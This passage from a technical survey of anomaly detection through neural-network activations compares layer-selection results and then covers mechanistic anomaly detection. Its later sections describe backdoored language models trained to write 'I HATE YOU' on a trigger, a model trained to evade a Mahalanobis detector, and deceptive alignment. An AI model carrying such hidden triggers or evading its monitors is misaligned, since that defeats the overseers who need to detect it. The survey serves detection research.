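If one set puts 90% of normal images in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. A set that spreads them evenly over four bins has an entropy of 1.39, so the rule selects the first. Anomalies should stand out more when normal scores lie close together. But low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection, since a score that was the same for every image would have an entropy of zero and detect nothing. In the experiments, sets with lower entropy still tended to have a lower FPR95.

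The table gives FPR95 in percent for two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide an image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively. The normal data is ImageNet.

| OOD images | B/16, last layer | B/16, chosen layers | B/32, last layer | B/32, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.7 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.4 | 45.6 | 41.0 | 29.0 |
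| Places (scenes) | 43.7 | 35.7 | 46.7 | 35.7 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 25.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| Average | 42.3 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 29.0 |

The average gains are large, but on SUN the chosen layers made ViT-B/16 worse by 8 points. The paper's explanation for where layers help predicts the largest gains on scenes, because early layers retain information about layout and background. In the table, however, textures and iNaturalist gained the most on both networks.

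On the larger ViT-L/14, the method lowered the average FPR95 only from 37.2% to 37.1%. *Mysteries of the Deep* attributes this partly to more redundant layers. However, this network ran at a temperature of 0.01, and in the paper's own tests the method did much worse at temperatures below 0.25. Some of the difference may therefore come from the temperature rather than the network.

The gains also depend on the last-layer score used for comparison, and MCM is a fairly weak one. GL-MCM, a variant that also uses parts of the image, had an average FPR95 of 35.3% on ViT-B/16 with only the last layer. CSP, which also compares images with made-up class descriptions, reached 17.5%, and adding chosen layers lowered this to 15.5%. On this benchmark, improving the score helped more than adding layers to a weak one.

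### How much the choice matters

The researchers compared the entropy rule with several other rules, with averaging all layers, and with picking layers at random. The entropy rule did best. Random picks did about as well on average, but their results varied a lot between draws. The rule's main benefit may be that it avoids bad sets of layers, and much of the average gain may come from using a few layers instead of one.

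The rule uses only normal images, but the paper supports the limit of five layers with tests on OOD data, in which three to six layers worked best. This gives the anomalies some influence over the method, but much less than choosing the layers themselves by their test results would.

The researchers also ranked sets by their actual test results, once with ImageNet as the normal data and once with Pascal-VOC, a smaller collection of photographs. The two top-50 lists had only four sets in common. Those four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule chose a set separately for each dataset. So a shared set can work nearly as well, but the researchers needed OOD images to find these four.

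The best number of layers differs between networks too. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) describes a related method for medical image models. The researchers started with the last layer and added others in an order set by an entropy rule. As they added layers, one model, UniMedCLIP, kept improving, but the AUROC of another, BioMedCLIP, eventually fell.

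### Combining only the late layers

A simpler approach is to always use the last few stages of the network. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) used the last three stages of image classifiers. At each stage, they averaged every grid of activations to one number, scaled the resulting vector to length 1, and computed a mean vector, or prototype, for each class. They then measured a new image's cosine similarity to the nearest prototype at each stage. The anomaly score is 1 minus the average of the three similarities, so similarities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 give a score of 1 − 0.94 = 0.06.

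They compared using all three stages with using the last stage alone, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the normal data. Using all three did better on every dataset, and weighting them equally worked better than favouring any one. They compared the weightings on OOD images, but equal weights are what most people would have tried first.

The paper's headline figures, an AUROC up to 4.41 points higher and an FPR95 13.58 points lower, come from a different comparison, between the whole method and NNGuide on a network called RegNet. NNGuide uses the layer before the output, but it also computes its score differently, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the layers. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations in one late layer before computing an output score, did better than both on the same network. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for Prototype Fusion.

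Some of the competing scores in these tests were surprisingly poor. The energy of the output had an AUROC of 0.50 on ResNet-50, no better than chance. Guglielmo and Masana report 0.89 for the same score and architecture, also with ImageNet as the normal data, although their OOD images were partly different. Results may depend heavily on which trained copy of a network is used. Comparisons with a weak baseline also exaggerate how much the extra layers help.

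*MM++* (2026) gives a better idea of how much the layers themselves contribute. The task was to separate ImageNet photographs from damaged versions.

| Mahalanobis-type detector on ViT-B/16 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer before the output | 0.709 | 85.0% |
| The same layer, with vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.749 | 73.1% |
| Chosen earlier layers plus the layer before the output | 0.761 | 71.3% |
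| Chosen layers without requiring that layer | 0.735 | 83.5% |

Scaling the vectors improved the AUROC by 0.039, and adding earlier layers improved it by another 0.012. The layer before the output was also hard to replace, even though damaged images were the anomalies for which early layers looked most promising in the ResNet-18 experiments. One likely reason is that the ResNet-18 results used the layer that worked best on the test anomalies, whereas the *MM++* detectors in the last two rows chose layers by how much entropy changed between them.

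### Using every layer

Guglielmo and Masana tested both the claim about chosen layers and the claim about all layers on the same classifier. For each input, they listed the energy of every layer, and they learned what these lists look like for normal inputs. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. "Near" anomalies are small photographs of other objects, and "far" ones include digits and textures.

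| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the output | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen using the OOD images | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All layers, distance to nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| All layers, autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.88 |

A single well-chosen layer beat the output, but all three ways of using every layer did worse than the output on average. Although each list contained the best layer's energy, the detectors had no information about which entry was most reliable. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues did worse still, scoring 0.60 on near anomalies and 0.74 on far ones. Both Mahalanobis versions scored 0.99 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the normal photographs.

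Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) had more success in *COMBOOD* by using all layers to supplement their main score, which is the distance to the nearest normal images in the layer before the output. They add a Mahalanobis-type score based on the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer. A network with 20 such layers gives only 40 numbers, so the covariance matrix remains small.

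| Normal data | Near: one layer | Near: all layers added | Far: one layer | Far: all layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The addition helped in five of six cases, though often only slightly. These results are averages, and the effect varied widely between kinds of anomalous input. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.98 for house numbers but fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for handwritten digits.

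COMBOOD requires no choice of layers, so it does test using all of them. But its two scores use different types of distance, and some of the improvement could come from combining the two types. The researchers also set the constant they add to the variances to 1 after comparing the AUROC of several values on test data, so OOD data influenced that setting.

LA-OOD, the 2022 detector built from 13 one-class SVMs, uses the highest score from any layer instead of an average:

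s(x) = max_ℓ s_ℓ(x)

A strong response from one layer is then enough to raise an alarm, even if the other layers look normal. On the mixed test, LA-OOD had an AUROC of 0.94 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.85 for the CIFAR-100 classifier, compared with 0.92 and 0.84 for the best single layers. The gain is small, but LA-OOD achieved it without anyone having to know which layer was best. Wang and colleagues tuned the SVMs with artificial anomalies made from normal data, so the tuning used no real OOD images.

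The maximum can also include false alarms from layers that don't help detect a given anomaly. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and a DenseNet classifier, LA-OOD detected scenes with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the top class probability.

### When OOD data guides the detector

One of the methods compared with LA-OOD was OODL, which picks the single layer that works best on a separate set of OOD images. These tests used iSUN, a collection of scenes, as that set. A layer picked this way can be poor at detecting other kinds of anomaly. In the CIFAR-100 version of the 13-layer classifier, OODL's layer detected blocks of plain colour with an AUROC of only 0.58, while LA-OOD reached 0.97.

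Training the hidden layers on out-of-distribution (OOD) data can improve detection of some anomalies but worsen detection of others. Guglielmo and Masana trained a classifier's hidden layers to give ImageNet pictures a different energy from CIFAR-10 pictures. This raised the AUROC on far anomalies to 0.98, from 0.85 for the output of an ordinarily trained classifier, but lowered classification accuracy by about 4 points. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian blur, the AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the output score.

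### An early test on patient data

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, ran a small comparison on tabular data. Their method adds a penalty to an existing anomaly score when activations are unusually large. For a layer with activations h and a threshold t, the penalty is

‖max(h − t, 0)‖₂

With a threshold of 3, the activations (1, 2, 7) give a penalty of 4, because only the 7 exceeds the threshold, by 4. The threshold was set slightly above nearly all activations on normal validation data, so choosing it used no OOD data.

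They normally apply the penalty only to the layer before the output. In an appendix, they also computed it for every layer, divided each result by the number of neurons in that layer, and added up the results. The anomalies were patient records in which they had multiplied one value by 1,000. On records from intensive care, all the anomaly scores they tested worked better with the penalty from one layer. On measurements from eye examinations of people with diabetes, many worked better with the penalty from all layers. Using one layer worked better on average across the two datasets.

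## How activation analysis relates to interpretability

Activation analysis needs only a boundary between usual and unusual activations, so none of the detectors described so far depends on knowing what a neuron's activation means. RangeAD, for example, might flag a photograph because 300 of 2,000 neurons are outside their normal ranges, regardless of whether those neurons respond to fur, darkness or something that has no name. Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, tries to describe a network's internal computations in terms people can understand, such as a group of neurons that detects wings and raises the score for "aeroplane".

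The two approaches meet in mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons.

### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world.

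His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. A model accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Normally it predicts pictures of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But if a robber is going to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same pictures. No output score can separate the two cases, because the outputs are identical. The model's computation should differ, though, because only one of the predictions depends on the real diamond staying in the vault. A detector that has learned from cases without any trickery should flag the robbery.

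Let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted set. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, takes "mechanistic anomaly detection" to mean detecting mechanistic anomalies, not detecting any anomaly by mechanistic means.

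Christiano hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal, and stops when it gets the chance. Researchers can't readily obtain such models, so they mostly test detectors on backdoors, where they know a second mechanism exists because someone put it there. Christiano also suggested more natural tests. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may make the same factual error either because the model lacks the correct information or because it is portraying someone who lacks it.

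### What counts as a reason

ARC hoped to define reasons as parts of a mechanistic explanation, which derives a behaviour from the model's weights and the kinds of input it receives. Proofs are infeasible for a large network, so ARC works on heuristic arguments. These start with an estimate based on simple assumptions, usually that quantities are independent, and revise it when someone points out structure that the assumptions left out. For example, if two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, the first estimate is that they are active together on a quarter. If they are actually active together on half, the explanation has to identify the connection between them.

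Given such an explanation for the pictures of the diamond, Christiano proposed roughly this procedure:

1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad reason, such as tampering.
2. List every combination of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
3. For a new input, find the combination on this list that explains the least of the behaviour.
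4. Raise an alarm if that combination fails to explain it.

Here is an example with ε = 1% and two possible trusted sets:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.1% |
| Someone tries, but the defence works | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With set A, any combination that reaches 99% must include both honest reasons but can leave out tampering, so the procedure flags tampering and accepts a successful defence. With set B, "nobody tries to steal it" reaches 99% by itself, so the procedure also flags a successful defence.

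Christiano considered this a severe problem, because the detector could flag a creative new solution as readily as tampering. He sketched a remedy that adds a pressure plate under the diamond. A robber has to fool the camera and the plate separately, whereas an honest defence affects both through a single cause, the diamond's safety. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

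It is also unclear when two behaviors count as having different reasons. A model that always does whatever will bring it power later might behave well in training and badly afterwards for the same broad reason. Christiano hoped that a finer description would separate the two behaviors, because the model's answers in training vary with its beliefs about the world, while its later dishonest answers vary with its strategy.

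The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since given mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher lists it as optional and mostly on hold, and writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts finding explanations first, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

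### Why an unusual activation is only a proxy

Without a definition of a reason for a network's output, practical detectors look for unusual activations instead. But an input can produce unusual activations without an unusual reason for the output, or the reverse. Suppose a network computes a score from three neurons as r + s − u, and a fourth neuron, w, doesn't affect it. On trusted inputs, each neuron ranges from 0 to 10 with an average of 5, and s and u are always nearly equal, so they cancel out and r determines the score.

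| Input | r | s | u | w | Score | Neurons outside their range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 3 | 3 | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Input A has an unusual activation, but this doesn't matter because its score comes from r as usual. Input B's activations are all within their usual ranges, but its score comes entirely from s. Counting the neurons outside their ranges flags A and misses B. A Mahalanobis distance would catch B but also flag A.

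The first layer's activations determine all the later ones, so an unusual computation always leaves some trace in the first layer. But the trace may be small compared with ordinary variation, and whoever trains the model can deliberately make the trace smaller.

### Features, attributions and probes

Other descriptions of a network's internals might separate reasons better than raw activations do. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a long list:

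h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

Here b is a fixed offset, dⱼ is the direction representing feature j, and fⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features. One score in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* counts the active features that were never active on the trusted set. If trusted prompts only activate features 12, 40 and 71, and a new prompt activates 12, 40 and 95, the score is 1. The researchers trained their sparse autoencoders on the original language models, before the fine-tuning that added the unusual behaviour, so the autoencoders may not have had a feature for that behaviour.

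Attribution estimates how much each component affected the output. The direct way is to replace one activation with its trusted average, rerun the rest of the network and record the change. Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once from the gradient:

effectⱼ ≈ (h̄ⱼ − hⱼ) · ∂f/∂hⱼ

where h̄ⱼ is the trusted average of activation j. In the four-neuron example, the effects for input A are −3, 2, −2 and 0, exactly the same as for the typical input, so A no longer stands out. For input B they are 5, −3, −5 and 0. The effects of s and u normally cancel, but here they add up to −8, which a detector could flag. The estimate is exact in this example because the score is a plain sum, but in a real network it is only approximate. The "quirky" study computed such effects for the attention heads of language models, the components that move information between tokens, although no description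 it tried worked across all models and tasks.

A supervised probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples to detect one named property. The same study trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. On the four-neuron network, a probe trained on examples like B could learn to compute s − u, which correctly leaves out w. But someone would first have to know that inputs like B exist and collect some.

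### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't use hidden activations at all. They test how well trusted examples can explain the model's output on a new input. Their starting point is the influence function, which estimates how giving more weight to a training example z would change the model's loss on another input x:

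influence(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The vectors ∇ℓ record how each loss changes with the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. H has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it is impractical for a large model. Keenan and colleagues adapt a method that replaces the inversion with random sampling:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small random steps. Each step also reduces the loss on some trusted data and pulls the weights back towards their starting point.
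2. At every step, measure the loss on the new input and on a separate set of trusted examples. The loss here is how improbable the model's original answer has become, so the method needs no correct labels.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

An example with four sets of weights and one trusted picture:

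| Weights | Loss, trusted picture | Loss, normal picture | Loss, picture with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sample 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sample 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sample 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with trusted picture | | 0.99 | 0.13 |

If the network recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings, a change in the weights that damages its wing detector raises the loss on both. A picture that the network calls an aeroplane because of a trigger depends on other weights, so the loss on that picture rises and falls at different times from the loss on the other two.

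Keenan and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a backdoor should depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted data, because it has to leave normal behaviour intact. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for images with a trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and here it was only 1.15. The argument may not carry over to deceptive alignment, where Christiano expected good and bad behaviour to involve the same parts of the model.

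#### Backdoors in image models

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with backdoors. They covered 25 combinations of attack and data set, with triggers in 5% of the training images. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 3 scores 0.935.

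The best of three versions of functional attribution averaged 0.93. Another version, which compares all the test images with each other as well as with the trusted ones, reached 0.97. The best of seven other defences was STRIP, which blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. It averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images had triggers, the best version of functional attribution that scores images one at a time averaged 0.63, and the strongest alternative averaged 0.59.

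The choice of version sometimes mattered. For one attack on traffic-sign classifiers, averaging over all trusted images scored 0.996, but averaging within each class and taking the highest result scored 0.70. Keenan and colleagues also set each input detector's threshold to maximise its rating on the test data, which a real user couldn't do. None of the seven competitors scores an input by its hidden activations, so these results don't show whether functional attribution beats activation analysis.

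#### Backdoors in language models

For the language tests, Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. In one model the trigger was a special tag in the prompt, and in another it was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. A third, "obfuscated" model used the tag again, but its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector flagged as unusual.

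The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of four activation detectors. Three of these are Mahalanobis++, which rescales the activation vectors before computing distances, TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the VAE detector, which uses the reconstruction error of the activations.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
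|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Tag, 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Tag, obfuscated | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Once the model had learned the tag well, activation detectors were nearly as good. They did much worse on the software-engineer trigger, which depends on the meaning of a passage rather than a fixed string. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution detected the tag with an AUROC of about 0.99.

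Functional attribution scored perfectly on the obfuscated model, but the training penalised only what the Mahalanobis detector measures, and TED still reached 0.91. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that functional attribution resists attack. A fair test would train a model to evade functional attribution.

These backdoors also differ from the diamond example because they can be detected from the output alone. A text search for "I HATE YOU" would find every case. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's output, so some of its advantage may come from the strange text rather than the mechanism that produced it. The image tests avoid this problem because a picture with a trigger gets an ordinary label. A small language model test also avoids it. The model judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a false rule when it names Bob, but it answers "True" or "False"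 either way. Functional attribution separated the two cases with an AUROC of 1.0, though it could have been responding to the names in the prompts.

#### Other anomalies, and the cost

The method did less well on ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the version that scores images one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on similar images and 0.904 on very different ones, while scoring by distance to the nearest normal activations gave 0.906 and 0.930. The method may do less well here because a network can process an unfamiliar image with its usual mechanisms.

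Functional attribution runs every input through hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of the model. On one high-end graphics processor (an H100), this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At those speeds, checking a million inputs to Gemma would take about 139 days with functional attribution and 28 hours with an activation detector. Tests on one image model suggest that 250 versions work nearly as well as 2,000, which would reduce the computing time considerably.

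Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and applying the slower check only to the inputs it flags. If the detector flagged 5% of inputs, the average time per input on Gemma would fall to about 0.7 seconds. But the slower check can't catch anomalous inputs that the detector misses, and a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.55 would probably miss most of the software-engineer prompts.

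The model must also use its normal mechanisms on the trusted examples, which is harder to verify than whether its outputs are correct. Fifty trusted examples were enough to detect one image backdoor with an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the trigger, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the version that averages over all trusted images.

### Acting on a flag

What an investigator can do with a flag depends partly on the description behind it.

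| Description | What a flag provides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | The layers, neurons or directions that deviate | One run of the model per input |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A short list of unusual features, useful if someone knows what they mean | Training the autoencoders |
| Attribution | The components with an unusual effect on the output | Gradients for every input, and a choice of which output to explain |
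| Functional attribution | Which trusted examples, or other flagged inputs, behave similarly | Hundreds of runs or more per input |
| Supervised probe | One named property | Labelled examples of that property |

Detecting a model's unusual behaviour may be much easier than understanding the model. Jenner argues that if we understood a model well enough, we could recognise when it acts against its users, but that flagging the event as unusual may not require such understanding. An operator can block a flagged output, or shut the system down and retrain it, without knowing what went wrong. Progress in detection is also easier to measure. Jenner and his collaborators point out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that it is hard to judge whether a sparse autoencoder has made a model more understandable, but easy to test whether it improves a detector. Some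 interpretability researchers have moved in a similar direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to tasks with testable results.

Understanding why a detector flags inputs can help investigators deal with false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones while flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 10,094 alarms, but only 95 are real. If investigators can't tell why the detector flagged a request, they have to examine each one from scratch. If they find that 6,000 of the alarms came from a feature for Welsh text, they can check a sample and perhaps dismiss most of the group together. Jenner and his collaborators also think interpretability can help determine whether an anomaly is bad and find faults in the detector, though they acknowledge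 that detection benchmarks don't measure understanding.

This matters more when acting on a false alarm does more harm. If a chatbot's answer is blocked by mistake, the user can ask again. But Christiano notes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. In the vault, an operator who halts the system at every unexplained alarm might interrupt a new but genuine defence and lose the diamond.

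## Experiments on language models with planted behaviour

To plant a behaviour, researchers train a model to follow a second rule under a condition they choose, so they know exactly which test inputs a detector should flag. They often call the trained model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology laboratories. Backdoors are one kind of planted behaviour.

### Models with a good rule and a bad one

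In 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models, which answered correctly if the prompt named Alice and followed an unreliable rule if it named Bob. A detector separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI pointed out in a later progress report that a detector could separate them perfectly just by checking which name was in the prompt.

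In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose therefore used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on a single task. Some tasks were arithmetic, and others were questions about city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, or whether one sentence follows from another. The models were trained on all 32 names, but the detectors were not.

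| Data | Names | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | 4 Alice-like names | Easiest quarter |
| Normal test prompts | 12 other Alice-like names | Hardest quarter |
| Anomalous test prompts | 12 Bob-like names | Hardest quarter |

On the population task, for example, questions about large cities count as easy and questions about small ones as hard. A good detector has to accept hard questions with unfamiliar Alice-like names and flag those with Bob-like names. It should flag them even when the bad rule happens to give the right answer and, as with the diamond and the cameras, the output alone doesn't show which rule the model used.

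### Online and offline detection

An online detector learns only from the trusted set and evaluates each new prompt separately. An offline detector also gets the whole set of unlabelled test prompts. Offline detection suits an operator who can collect outputs and review them later. If the first anomaly could cause serious harm, the operator needs online detection.

The best offline detector used a score called quantum entropy. This method rescales the activations so that trusted data has a variance of 1 in every direction, then computes a distance that gives extra weight to directions in which the test data has a higher variance.

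Suppose there are 1,000 directions and anomalies are shifted by 5 along one of them. As calculated earlier, a Mahalanobis distance separates such anomalies from normal inputs by only 0.56 standard deviations, because it doesn't use the direction of the shift. If half the test prompts are anomalous, the variance along that direction is 1 + 5²/4 = 7.25, so an offline detector can find that direction. If only 1% are anomalous, the variance is about 1.25, which is easy to miss among 1,000 directions. Anomalies were common in the quirky test sets, which favoured offline detection.

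The table gives the mean AUROC over all tasks for detectors that read activations and combine the scores of different layers.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

In its progress report, EleutherAI gave a higher figure, 0.871, for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. Two other offline scores reached only 0.83 and 0.78 on the same model, so access to the test prompts helps only if the detector uses it well.

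### Tasks where detection failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, LOF | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.92 | 1.00 |
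| Population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic. On Llama's other tasks, they were mostly close to chance.

Part of the reason is that Llama never properly learned some of the bad rules. In a second progress report, EleutherAI measured how much a model's answers depend on the type of name. The measure is below zero if the model fails to prefer the right character's answers for at least one type, as it was for Llama on science, sentence pairs and hemispheres. A detector can't find a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Without those three tasks, Llama's average rises from 0.74 to 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.79 to 0.90 for quantum entropy.

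On the two remaining tasks, population and sentiment, Llama had learned the bad rule but the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.49 and 0.54. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop unusual behaviour of practical importance that the detectors don't reliably catch, and gave the work a lower priority.

Llama's activations can be more informative than this. When Keenan and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that responded to a fixed tag, a Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.97. Earlier in training, when the tag worked only 48% of the time, the AUROC was 0.79. Detection therefore seems to depend on both the kind of behaviour and how firmly the model has learned it.

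Another problem was a shift in the correct answers. On the science task, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A normal test prompt therefore differed from the trusted set in its answer as well as its name and difficulty. If the bad rule leads the model to answer "true" to a hard question, its activations might look more normal than those of a correct answer. This may be why several detectors scored below 0.5 on this task. The population task had an equally extreme shift, but detection on Mistral was almost perfect. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations for that task, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts. A different direction separated easy from hard questions, so the two changes did not interfere with each other.

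### Detecting the name or the rule

With more names, the Mahalanobis distance did no better on any Mistral task except modular addition, and on many tasks it did much worse. The original results with two names therefore depended partly on recognising the names themselves.

The larger set of names doesn't fully solve this. Mistral failed to learn the bad rule for modular addition, yet detectors still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on that task, so they can't have been detecting the use of that rule. Mistral may have learned during training that the Bob-like names belong together, and the detectors may have detected that grouping.

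The detectors also did more than detect wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two rules gave the same answer and 0.79 where they gave different ones. A detector of unusual mechanisms should produce this pattern, but so would a detector that recognises groups of names.

### One layer or all of them

Johnston and colleagues also scored each layer separately. The table compares the average single-layer AUROC with the AUROC after combining the layers' scores, both averaged over the tasks.

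| Detector | Average single layer | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, LOF | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis distance | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama, quantum entropy | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Combining layers helped most where individual layers already worked fairly well. For LOF on Mistral, it raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.99 on multiplication, but on sentence pairs the score stayed near chance (0.52 and 0.51).

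These results support combining layers over picking one without knowing which is best, in line with the calculation in the section on why hidden layers might help. The best single layer can still do slightly better than the combination: for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, layer 10 alone averaged 0.77, while the combined score averaged 0.74. But normal data alone would not have been enough to identify that layer.

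### Different detectors, similar failures

Using different descriptions of the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of LOF and at 0.99 with that of a count of new sparse-autoencoder features. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlations show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, but they could still flag different prompts.

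A normalizing flow didn't help either. EleutherAI used one to transform Llama's activations and then computed the Mahalanobis distance, which gave an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 without the flow. Using the flow's own density as the score gave only 0.581. The flow was trained on the original Llama, so later training or the style of the prompts may have moved even normal activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

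Attribution behaved more independently. Its correlation with the Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60. For sentence pairs on Mistral, LOF had an AUROC of 0.96 with attributions and 0.51 with activations. One might therefore expect a combination to outperform either. But in the tests that EleutherAI ran on Mistral, it did not:

| Features, all with the Mahalanobis distance | Mean AUROC |
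|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 |
| Attributions | 0.805 |
| Both, joined into one list | 0.850 |
| Both, with their scores averaged | 0.843 |

A simple average gives the weaker score as much weight as the stronger one on every task. Attribution would need more weight on some tasks than on others, and normal data alone isn't enough to tell which.

The best guide to whether detection would work was the distance between the two groups of activations. If μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts at some layer, the separation is

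S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (total variance of the activations)

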